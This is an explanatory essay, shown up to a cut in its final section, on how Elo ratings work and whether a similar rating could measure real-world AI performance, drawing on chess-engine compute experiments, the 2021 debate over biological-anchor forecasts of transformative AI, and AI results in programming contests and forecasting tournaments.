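# An Elo rating for real-world performance, and whether it would measure transformative AI

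## The question and how chess ratings work

An Elo rating is a number for a competitor's strength, set so that the difference between two competitors' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, began work on the system in 1959, when he chaired a committee reviewing the ratings of the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The USCF has used his system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Chess programs and football teams now have Elo ratings too. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) called his method universal, fit for any activity in which individuals or teams compete in pairs.

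In 2021 a dispute about AI forecasting raised the possibility of extending that claim to a rating for getting things done in the real world. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, had attacked forecasts that estimate when human-level AI will arrive from the amount of computation, or compute, used by brains or evolution. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman defended giving compute "pride of place" in such forecasts, because it has grown so much faster than the human labour going into AI. Charlie Steiner replied that in chess, enormous increases in compute give a program of fixed design only modest gains in Elo. If "general navigation of the real world" gains as little from extra hardware, or less, he argued, then the falling price of compute does not show that hardware is the main driver of progress.

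Steiner did not define what it means to navigate the real world. The most natural reading is acting effectively toward goals in open-ended, real situations, such as running a business or completing a research project. There is no accepted scale for that ability. His argument therefore compares a measured curve (chess strength against compute) with one that nobody could draw, because its vertical axis has no units.

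Vanessa Kosoy described this gap in the same thread, after Mark Xu suggested expressing what transformative AI requires as a quantity of compute, counted at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Kosoy asked how to quantify the performance this takes, and whether anyone had a "real life elo" for modern algorithms to compare with a human one. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 operations would probably be enough, and pointed to longer write-ups for the meaning of the unit. Kosoy answered that she was asking what the quantity even meant, not how large it was. Her complaint seems fair, because compute measures what goes into a system, a rating measures what comes out, and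 how to convert one to the other was what was in dispute.

They were arguing over a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that centred on the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as no longer plausible. Kosoy's question does not depend on the date. Understanding what an answer would involve requires knowing what an Elo number is. It is simpler and contains less information than most people who quote one think.

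### From a rating gap to a prediction

Elo's own summary is that differences in rating convert into scoring probabilities, and scoring percentages convert back into differences. For player A with rating Ra and player B with rating Rb, the usual formula for A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

"Expected score" means average points per game, where a win earns 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is one half. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, the power of ten is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. B's expected score is then 0.091, so A scores ten points for each point B scores. The formula uses 400 so that a gap of that size means odds of 10 to 1. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* states the rule as A being ten times more likely to win, which is equivalent if we ignore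 draws. Widening the gap by another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100 to 1, however high or low the two players are rated.

When a player rated 2000 faces one rated 1800, the gap is 200, so the exponent is −0.5. Ten to that power is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. Those could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws, and the ratings don't show which.

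After the game comes the update:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K at 20, if the 2000 player wins, they gain 20 × (1 − 0.76), or 4.8 points, and the opponent loses the same number. If they draw, the favourite loses 5.2 points to the opponent. If the 1800 player wins, they gain 15.2 points and the favourite loses 15.2. The ratings become 1984.8 and 1815.2, the gap shrinks to about 170, and the forecast for the next game drops from 76% to 73%.

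If the favourite really does score 76%, its many small gains and few large losses cancel out, and the ratings stay roughly where they are. If the two players are equally strong, the favourite loses 5.2 points per game on average at first, and the gap closes. Nobody needs to know the right ratings at the start, as long as people keep playing.

A larger K makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them less steady. FIDE's rating regulations (2023) set K at 40 for newcomers until they have completed 30 games, at 20 for established players who have stayed below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. Juniors below 2300 also get 40, since they improve fast. For competitors that do not change between games, such as a fixed version of an AI model, all the ratings can be fitted to all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, instead of being updated after each game.

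The curve is an assumption, and chess officials have had to revisit it. Elo supposed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo. The difference between two such performances has a standard deviation of about 283 points, which gives a player with a 400-point advantage an expected score of 0.92. FIDE's official table still uses that figure. Later measurements did not fit the bell curve, as ChessBase India's *The Origin and Accuracy of Elo Rating* recounts, and statisticians moved to the logistic curve in the formula above, which gives the same player 0.909.

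At a gap of 200 points, both curves give the stronger player an expected score of 0.76, but they differ at large gaps. At 800 points, the logistic formula gives the weaker player an expected one point in a hundred games, while FIDE's table rounds this to zero. Such small differences have practical effects. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains that FIDE used to count any gap above 400 as 400, so a grandmaster gained at least 0.8 points for every win over an amateur, however weak. FIDE has since lifted the cap for players rated 2650 and above. A player rated 2650 now gains nothing for beating one rated 1900, and loses 5 points for a draw.

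Actual games also don't always follow the official table. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, cites his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments played between 2010 and 2014, in which outcomes departed from FIDE's published probabilities. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the entire scale, after a study by its Qualification Commission that built on a proposal by Jeff Sonas. FIDE had to repair the link between rating gaps and results after half a century of use, even though chess has about the best data a rating system could have.

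### What the number does not contain

Forecasts from chess ratings depend only on the difference between the players' ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change none of them. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and a player rated 2400 is not twice as good as one rated 1200. Elo classed his scale as an interval scale, like Celsius. He added that Celsius is fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water, and that the kilogram was defined by a piece of metal kept at Sèvres, while the chess scale has neither fixed points nor a reference object. FIDE's regulations describe the scale as "arbitrary".

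Elo originally meant 1500 to be the median rating of players keen enough to join the USCF, according to notes from the University at Buffalo. In a 1982 interview with Badger Chess, he said he had kept the general features of an older scale to avoid confusing people, but had given meaning to the differences between ratings, which had been more or less arbitrary.

The scale still needs an anchor, a competitor whose rating is set by convention and from which all other ratings are measured. FIDE uses imaginary anchors for newcomers. It adds two draws against hypothetical opponents rated 1800 to their real games. A newcomer who scores 3 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1700 is thus treated as having scored 4 out of 7 against opponents averaging 1729. That score of 57% converts to a 50-point advantage, so the newcomer enters the list at 1779. If the imaginary opponents were rated 2800, the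 same games would produce a different rating.

An Elo rating also measures skill only relative to other players in the same pool. If every member of a club improved equally over a winter, their results against each other would stay the same, and so would their ratings. A 2000 in a school league can't be compared with a 2000 on FIDE's list until someone plays in both.

Two separate rating scales are easy to join once somebody has played in both groups. *Great Chess Quotes*, a forum thread, reproduces an article in which Elo describes how he did this for about 80 years of international chess. He calculated the historical ratings from an arbitrary norm, then shifted them all onto the USCF scale by using American masters who had competed both at home and abroad. Since a given rating difference meant the same on both scales, he needed to find only the size of the shift.

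A "real life elo" of 3000 would therefore mean nothing by itself. Kosoy's wording allows for this, since she asked for a number that one could compare with the human one. The unit also matters for Steiner's worry. Elo points measure odds on a logarithmic scale, so if a system's rating rises only with the logarithm of its compute, its odds against a fixed opponent rise as a power of compute. The same returns can look poor in points but respectable in odds, and one can't tell from the rating which of the two matters for the economy or for science.

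### What chess supplies

The mathematics applies to any pairwise contest, as Elo claimed, but chess ratings also rely on conditions that players take for granted. A rating for real-world navigation would have to meet the following five conditions or find a substitute for each.

1. Fixed rules. Every rated over-the-board game follows the same Laws of Chess, and FIDE sets minimum thinking times: an hour a side when both players are below 1800, ninety minutes when either has reached 1800, two hours when either has reached 2400. A win in Manila and a win in Reykjavik are the same kind of event, so it makes sense to add them up.

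2. An undisputed result. The game ends as 1, 0.5 or 0, and nobody has to form an opinion about whose play was better. That figure goes straight into the update. If instead two people write a plan for the same company, someone has to decide which plan won, and the rating then depends on the judge as well as on the competitors.

3. Equal starting conditions. Both sides have the same pieces, and normally the same clock. The exception is that White moves first, which is an advantage, and Lichess, the online chess site, lists the failure to account for this among the known faults of Elo's system. The remedy is cheap. *Glicko Boost*, a later rating method, adds a term for White's advantage to the rating difference before it computes the expected score. One can correct for a head start in this way when it is the same in every game and there are enough games to estimate it. Differences in money,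 contacts or legal standing are neither constant nor easy to estimate.

4. Many games. FIDE publishes no rating on fewer than five games against rated opponents, and five is very few. Between two equal players who never draw, five games leave a standard error of roughly 155 points on the gap between them, and a hundred games still leave about 35. Chess players can get through a hundred games in a year or two. A contest that takes six months and costs a million dollars will not happen a hundred times.

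5. A connected pool of opponents. The system compares players who have never met by way of opponents they share, so a chain of games has to link any two of them. Elo describes how national federations came onto one world scale because some of their members also played in FIDE's tournaments. The chain also needs results in both directions. A player who wins every game has no finite rating, since no gap is large enough to make the expected score exactly 1; FIDE's table calls the difference indeterminate and prints 800 for form's sake. An AI system that beat every human it met, or lost to every one, would be in the same position until someone found opponents of intermediate strength to put between them.

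## Why a forecaster wants the rating

A forecaster could use a rating for real-world performance to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Let R(A, C) be the rating of the best system that developers can build with algorithms A and compute C, and let R* be the rating at which a system counts as transformative. The forecast is the year in which R(A, C) first reaches R*. The forecaster needs a scale for R, the value of R* on that scale, and an estimate of how R depends on A and C.

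In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kosoy put the problem in nearly this form, as predicting when capability, a function of algorithms and compute at a given time, will reach the human level. In reply to Shulman's case for putting compute first, she argued that labour determines how fast algorithms improve. Even a constant number of researchers keeps improving them, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean that algorithms matter little.

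Of these quantities, only C is easy to measure. There are records of chip prices and data centre spending, and both follow trends. R has no agreed units, so nobody can say where R* lies, even if they define transformative AI by something as concrete as its effect on economic growth.

### Brain compute in place of a performance scale

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when transformative AI ("TAI") would arrive without using R. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, had asked her for the date. The human brain can do what people do, and researchers can estimate how much computation it performs. Cotra could therefore ask what it would cost to train a model that runs on roughly as much compute as a brain, without specifying how well a system must perform. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes compute in this framework as a concrete proxy for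 when TAI will arrive. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, describes the required performance in a phrase, saying that the brain-sized model has to do the hardest tasks humans do.

Cotra's main estimate starts with the compute the finished model would run on. She centres this on 10^16 operations per subjective second, meaning a second of thinking at human speed. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain, an allowance for how well the architectures of 2020 compared with biology. Existing neural networks have a fairly regular ratio of operations to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and from this she gets about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training is then

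training compute = F × H × K·P^α

where F is operations per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α, a scaling law fitted to past experiments, is the number of units of experience the model must learn from. H is the length of one unit in subjective seconds. Cotra calls it the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

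Depending on H, the median estimate falls between about 10^31 and 10^38 operations. H is Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she finds any value from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice of H alone accounts for most of the spread. Choosing H requires deciding what the model must be able to do. Cotra thinks that models trained on short horizons could take over or greatly speed up at least 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service calls, where an answer proves good or bad within minutes. But a transformative impact might require abilities that natural selection shaped over generations of several years each, in which case H would be long. R* was supposed to settle which abilities are needed, but her forecast leaves that open, with a resulting uncertainty of seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

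The calculation then compares this requirement with the compute a project could afford in each future year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky accepts that one can extrapolate C. He objects that the date also depends on how fast knowledge of AI grows, and on how much compute a builder needs at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". For example, in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computation at 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, but there was still no human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec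 had no grounds for assuming that people can "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result".

Cotra does allow for better algorithms, which in her model halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. Yudkowsky tests this against the past. If better algorithms only multiply the effect of compute by a steadily growing factor, someone using 2006 techniques should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players a decade later. In 2006, researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep. Yudkowsky finds the conclusion about Go absurd, and also the idea that an advance in algorithms can be expressed as a multiple of compute.

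Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy reply that the estimate at least sets a soft upper bound. If a brain-sized network trained with today's methods would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford to train one, and sooner if somebody finds a cheaper method. He answers that it probably would not work. He suspected that a GPT-type network scaled up to brain size would level off not very far beyond GPT-3. That guess has not held up well. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, although developers found around 2024 that models do better when they spend more compute on each answer.

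Mark Xu offered a different defence in the 2021 thread. In his model, adding compute improves each algorithm up to a point, after which returns fall steeply. New algorithms mostly extend that range, so performance keeps rising with compute much as it did before. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should persist across very different algorithms. Nobody could check this for AI in general, because it lacks a common scale for old and new systems like the one chess has.

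### Slowing down a chess program

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a LessWrong user called hippke, measures R for a single fixed A, Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess engines. hippke ran about 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of Stockfish 8 and against older engines, varying the number of positions it could search. At full speed on recent hardware, it rates about 3,400. Limited to the speed of a good home computer from 1997, it still rates about 3,000. On a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994, it would rate 2,850, which was Garry Kasparov's level. IBM had needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, to beat Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish 8 could have done it on a desktop machine three years earlier, so the desktop machines of 1994 were already fast enough but lacked the software.

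In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the work and revised the date. The first version had matched Stockfish to old computers using general processor speed ratings. The second used benchmarks of how many positions per second Stockfish itself searches on old machines, and estimated that it would reach Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware. Programs of the period didn't reach that level on home computers until about 2006. The 1997 estimate is probably the better of the two, as hippke believes. The three-year error came from converting between compute and calendar years, which one might have expected to be easy.

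The second experiment also measured how Stockfish's rating changes with compute. It started with Stockfish searching 17.5 million positions per move, at a rating of 3302, and halved the number of positions twelve times. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the last, from about 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 335. The steps in between are uneven (one lowered it by 53 points and the next by 175), so the individual numbers aren't very reliable, but the loss per halving clearly tends to grow as compute shrinks.

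A similar series for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, is much smoother. hippke reproduces it in a comment, listing eleven doublings of the number of positions searched per move, from 2,000 to about 4 million. The first doubling adds 303 points and the last adds 79, with the gain shrinking at every step. Over the full series, the same program rises from about 1280, the level of a casual club player, to 3200, well beyond any human. However, the other ratings depend on the top one, which is an estimate.

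The reverse experiment, running an old program on a new computer, was harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against a modern Stockfish overnight. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which leaves its rating undefined. In a longer run on a rented machine, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it 941 points behind Stockfish, give or take 63. Rebel's rating was about 2689 on modern hardware and 2415 on a computer of its own day, so roughly 200 times as much compute raised its rating by 274 points.

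### Hardware or software

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, prompted these later experiments with a question and an offer of up to $10,000. He wanted to know how fast software improves because that affects what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. As he explained in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), researchers measure software progress by choosing a level of play and finding how much less compute a new program needs to reach it, but the result depends on the level they choose. Programmers write engines for the computers they have, so at modern strength a new engine benefits both from being better and from being designed for more powerful machines.

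He later compared the contributions of hardware and software in the 2021 thread, using hippke's graphs and Fritz, the engine that won the 1995 world computer championship. With software from about twenty years later, a team could have won that championship using roughly a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. With later hardware, the same result would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software. But if the target is 2015-level strength, software contributed far more, because the old engine's strength levels off as compute increases, and no practical amount of compute would bring it to that level.

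The other matches show the same dependence. In later runs by hippke, Rebel searching 16 million positions per move matched Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, so at that level the newer software needed only one 800th as many positions. The factor was 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which are about eight years apart. Hardware improvements closed half the rating gap between those two versions, but only 23% of the gap between Rebel and Stockfish, which are a quarter-century apart.

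Even the figure of one half depends on which other engines are in the pool. In the games Stockfish's developers run between new and old versions, the two versions are 631 points apart. On a public list that includes many other engines, the gap is 379 points. The 189 points gained from faster hardware are 30% of the first gap and 50% of the second.

Steiner suggested a formula for all this in the thread. Judging the curve by eye, he took a program's rating to be the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a term for software that grows steadily with time:

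R = log(log C) + t

If compute grows exponentially, one can choose units in which log C = t. The rating then rises at the rate 1/t + 1, where the first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1, and software contributes more afterwards, by a widening margin. He left out all the constants and warned against reading too much into the formula, but hippke independently fitted a double logarithm to the data. If something like this formula holds, the share of progress due to hardware depends on the period being measured.

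This bears on what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. She estimated the speed of algorithmic progress mainly from research into how much compute was needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. But matching a 2012 network had become an easy task, and Astral Codex Ten reports that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Frontier algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient every year, but Cotra had assumed about 1.3 times. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast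 moved from 2043 to 2030.

Both sides of the 2021 argument can claim some support. Progress has been smooth enough to extrapolate, as Cotra bet. Yudkowsky was right that the exchange rate between knowledge and compute was the weak point, although the estimate was wrong because it was too slow, not because a new paradigm made the calculation meaningless. A rating for real-world performance would have let someone measure the exchange rate at the level that mattered.

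### Do the returns diminish?

Whether Steiner was right that chess gives weak returns to compute depends on whether we measure them in Elo points or in odds. People who follow computer chess often quote a gain of 70 points per doubling of compute, which multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5.

Suppose a program starts level with its opponent and gains 70 Elo points each time its compute doubles. After ten doublings, it has 1,024 times the original compute and has gained 700 points. The return on each doubling is constant in Elo points, but each doubling adds more to the program's odds than the one before, and they rise from even to about 56 to 1. Its expected score rises from 50% to 98.3%, and an eleventh doubling would raise it only to 98.8%. Somebody paid per win would stop buying computers well before then, but somebody for whom every loss is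 a disaster might continue, because the eleventh doubling still removes a third of the remaining losses.

A natural dividing line is a gain of 400 × log10(2), or about 120 points, per doubling of compute, which means the odds of winning rise in proportion to compute. Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), found returns close to this in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained neural networks of many sizes on boards of several sizes. Over the range in which extra compute still helped, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. Jones noted that the same thing would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. He also found that the compute needed for a given standard of play rose predictably with board size, so results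 on small boards could be used to forecast results on larger ones.

Houdini's gains start far above the line of 120 points and end below it. The odds in this table are calculated from hippke's figures.

| Positions searched per move | Elo points gained | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 5.7 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 3.3 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 2.2 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 | 1.9 |
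| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 | 1.6 |

The program's odds therefore grew faster than its compute up to about half a million positions per move, even though each doubling added fewer points than the last. But at the top of Stockfish 8's range, doubling the compute added only 14 points, which multiplies the odds by 1.08, a small gain by any of these measures. Steiner's description of chess holds for a strong program on a fast machine, but not for the same program on a slow one.

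Odds against an opponent are an awkward unit for most real work. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* instead uses the spread of ability among human professionals. It roughly guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI system up by 1.2 standard deviations, while also making it somewhat faster and cheaper to run. This rests partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. A similar estimate for the Go program AlphaGo Zero gives 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The essay describes itself as speculative, and the error bars are huge. It also explains that one standard deviation is worth more in some jobs than in others. The best research scientist at an AI company gets far more done than the median one, so the returns to ability in that job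 seem to stay high throughout the human range. In another field, being much better than the best human might make little difference.

### What chess cannot settle

Software saved a factor of 32, 50 or 800 in chess alone, depending on the engines and the level of play, and there is no reason to expect any of these multipliers to hold in business or science. Shulman had cited the chess experiments among several lines of evidence that hardware contributes more than software. Christiano's comparison supports that claim at the playing strength of 1995 but contradicts it at the strength of 2015, and nobody knows which case a forecast of transformative AI resembles.

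A commenter on Christiano's question also pointed out a selection effect. Researchers study chess because it has a long history and a consistent measure of performance. But a problem has a long history only if nobody solved it quickly, so looking for long records tends to turn up fields where progress came from many small tricks. In other fields, a single paper has cut the compute required by many orders of magnitude. Christiano had already granted that chess is not the most relevant domain, but argued that returns to research may show a pattern across domains. If doubling the research effort doubles performance in several of them, that is some evidence about the next. This seems right, but chess is only one of the domains needed to establish such a pattern.

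Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play. Two players close to it will mostly draw, which reduces the measured gap between them. This probably explains some of the flattening in Stockfish's curve. We don't know whether running a company or a research programme has a comparable limit, or how far above the best humans it would be, so the curve there could flatten sooner than in chess or much later.

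Compute also improves chess play unusually directly, because the program has the complete rules and can try out millions of continuations by calculation alone. Finding out how customers will react to a price, or whether a drug works, usually requires waiting for real-world results, and a faster processor does not shorten the wait. Some tasks may also be impossible without a minimum of hardware, and hippke remarks in *Measuring hardware overhang* that no algorithm, however good, will drive a car on an Atari.

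The chess data therefore cannot establish Steiner's premise that extra compute helps as little in the real world as it does in chess. To test it, someone would have to repeat hippke's procedure outside chess, varying only one system's compute and rating each version in contests that resemble real work.

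## Contests with an objective result

Some contests outside chess also have results that nobody has to judge. They depend on whether a program passes its tests, whether a predicted event happens, how much money a shop makes or loses in a year, or whether a robot gets a cup into the sink. AI systems compete in all four kinds of contest, sometimes against people. A rating for real-world performance could most easily start with these contests, although each kind covers only a small part of what the rating is supposed to measure.

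### Programming contests

Codeforces, a website that holds live programming contests, comes closest to chess. Contestants have a couple of hours to solve a handful of problems, and automatic tests check whether each program works. Their rank depends on how many problems they solve, how quickly, and how many wrong programs they submit first. Codeforces ratings use the chess formula for the chance that one contestant finishes above another (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, *When Elo Lies*, 2026).

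AI models rarely get a rating by entering. Developers usually run the model on the problems of past contests, work out where it would have finished among the people who took part, and look for the rating that fits that place. *Solvita* (2026) sets out the procedure for one AI programming system, with the warning that the result is not an official Codeforces rating. For a model with rating r, in a contest against people with ratings r_i,

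expected number of people ahead = sum over all i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

The estimate is the r at which this sum equals the number of people who actually finished ahead.

In an invented contest with 500 people, 20 have a rating of 3000 and 480 have a rating of 2200. The model finishes 11th, so ten people are ahead of it. If its rating were 3000, the formula would give an expected 10 people from the stronger group and 4.8 from the weaker group ahead of it, which is too many. At 3100, the two figures are 7.2 and 2.7, which add up to 9.9, so the model's rating is about 3100.

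If the model submitted the same programs more slowly and 30 more people overtook it on time, 40 people would be ahead of it. Its fitted rating would fall by 380 points, to about 2720, even though it had solved the same problems. If it had finished first, it would have had no finite rating, like a chess player who wins every game.

Rating a model in timed programming contests requires deciding how fast it works. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its model o3. The researchers noted that a model can work on every problem at once and that its finishing time depends on how many chips are available, so they did not use real times. For each problem o3 solved, they gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. Over twelve contests, this produced a rating of 2724, higher than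 99.8% of competitors. The rating is based on the problems o3 solved and the pace of a typical human solver, so real times on a very large cluster would have produced a higher one.

The number of attempts matters as much. o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function helped choose up to ten to submit. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct, but o3's first submission passed. Ten programs picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. An earlier OpenAI system, o1-ioi, was rated 1807 without such a selection method and 2214 with one. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, just enough for gold. This kind of search is a real ability wherever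 answers can be tested easily and reliably, but a lawyer can't use it to find a winning brief, because a court won't accept thousands of attempts.

A model can be rated without counting its speed. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating after the contest, set so that a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) replaces human opponents with these rated problems, counting each accepted program as a win and each rejected one as a loss. A prior assumption about likely ratings keeps the estimate finite even if the model solves every problem. But the difficulty ratings come from timed contests, so a model with unlimited time is still compared with people who had two hours.

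Zheng and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by running five models on recent Codeforces contests. Submitting a model's failed programs before its correct one, instead of after, lowered its rating by up to 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 was rated 2070 in the second-hardest division and 948 in the easiest, although a competitor should get roughly the same rating against any field. Another model averaged 1832 across eight contests on its first run and 1483 on its third. These models are weaker than current ones, and most of the tests deliberately used the worst order of submissions, so the figures probably overstate the error in a careful evaluation.

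Small differences between the ratings developers claim for their models are meaningless. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives that model a rating of 3471, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* gives Google's model 3455. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) places an earlier DeepSeek model 23rd among human competitors. The developers reported all three figures themselves. These figures support the claim that the best models are near the top of the human range, but they can't show which model is stronger.

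Live contests remove some of these doubts. A system built by Nvidia researchers worked on the 2026 IOI problems during the event, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Ginsburg (2026) reports in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered an exhibition match at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. It solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two of those problems were solved by none of the 12 human finalists, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the other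 division, where contestants look for the best approximate answer to one large problem, the system scored about seven times as much as the best human, according to 안 in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, a report by the Korean broadcaster SBS.

None of these victories yields a rating, because nobody finished ahead of the AI. A single win can also overstate an AI's ability. ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder contest in December 2025, using about $1,300 worth of calls to other companies' models. But its estimated rating on the site ranked only 66th among active users, and its earlier placings ranged from 8th to 53rd, according to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026).

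Informal comparisons can be worse. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a test on a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved. He had a rating of 3659 and solved it 109 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a solution in twelve and a half minutes, but it had only that problem to work on, while the contestants had seven to solve in two hours. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after asking to run a check, because the testers had switched off its tools. It produced no program, so a results sheet would count this as a failure to solve the problem.

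### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, entrants assign probabilities to future events and are scored against what happens. The questions cover politics, prices and epidemics, a much wider range of subjects than programming puzzles. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters. People were still ahead at the time, but Metaculus projected that AI systems could pass its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

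On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. People and programs competed in a shared pool, answering the same questions under the same scoring rule, whereas most Codeforces ratings of AI do not come from a shared pool.

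The scoring rule rewards being close to the truth for longer, so an entrant who reaches the right forecast a week early earns an extra week of points. A program can reread the news every hour, which most people don't have time to do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that a language model does research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This speed is useful in real life too, but it differs from better judgement, and the final score combines the two. The article compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

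It is also hard to tell how much luck a single cup involves. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. His bot was also leading a separate AI-only competition, which suggests that luck was not the whole explanation. One could turn such results into an Elo rating by treating each question as a game, won by whoever scored better on it. But the questions are not independent. A war that moves the oil price can decide a dozen of them, so a hundred questions contain less information than a hundred games of chess.

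The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had reached parity with skilled forecasters on its own set of questions, meaning that the data could not show which group was better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* now describes AI as equal to or better than top humans on standard questions, but not yet on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. These questions matter for real-world navigation because, unlike a tournament forecaster, someone acting in the world has to choose between actions, which requires forecasting what each would lead to.

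### Businesses, markets and bargaining

A business owner has to act on forecasts, and the bank balance measures the result. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but they found that performance often deteriorates over a long run. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) reports that a run takes roughly two thousand messages, and that a second version lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) describes another version, the Arena, in which several agents each run a machine and compete. Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops.

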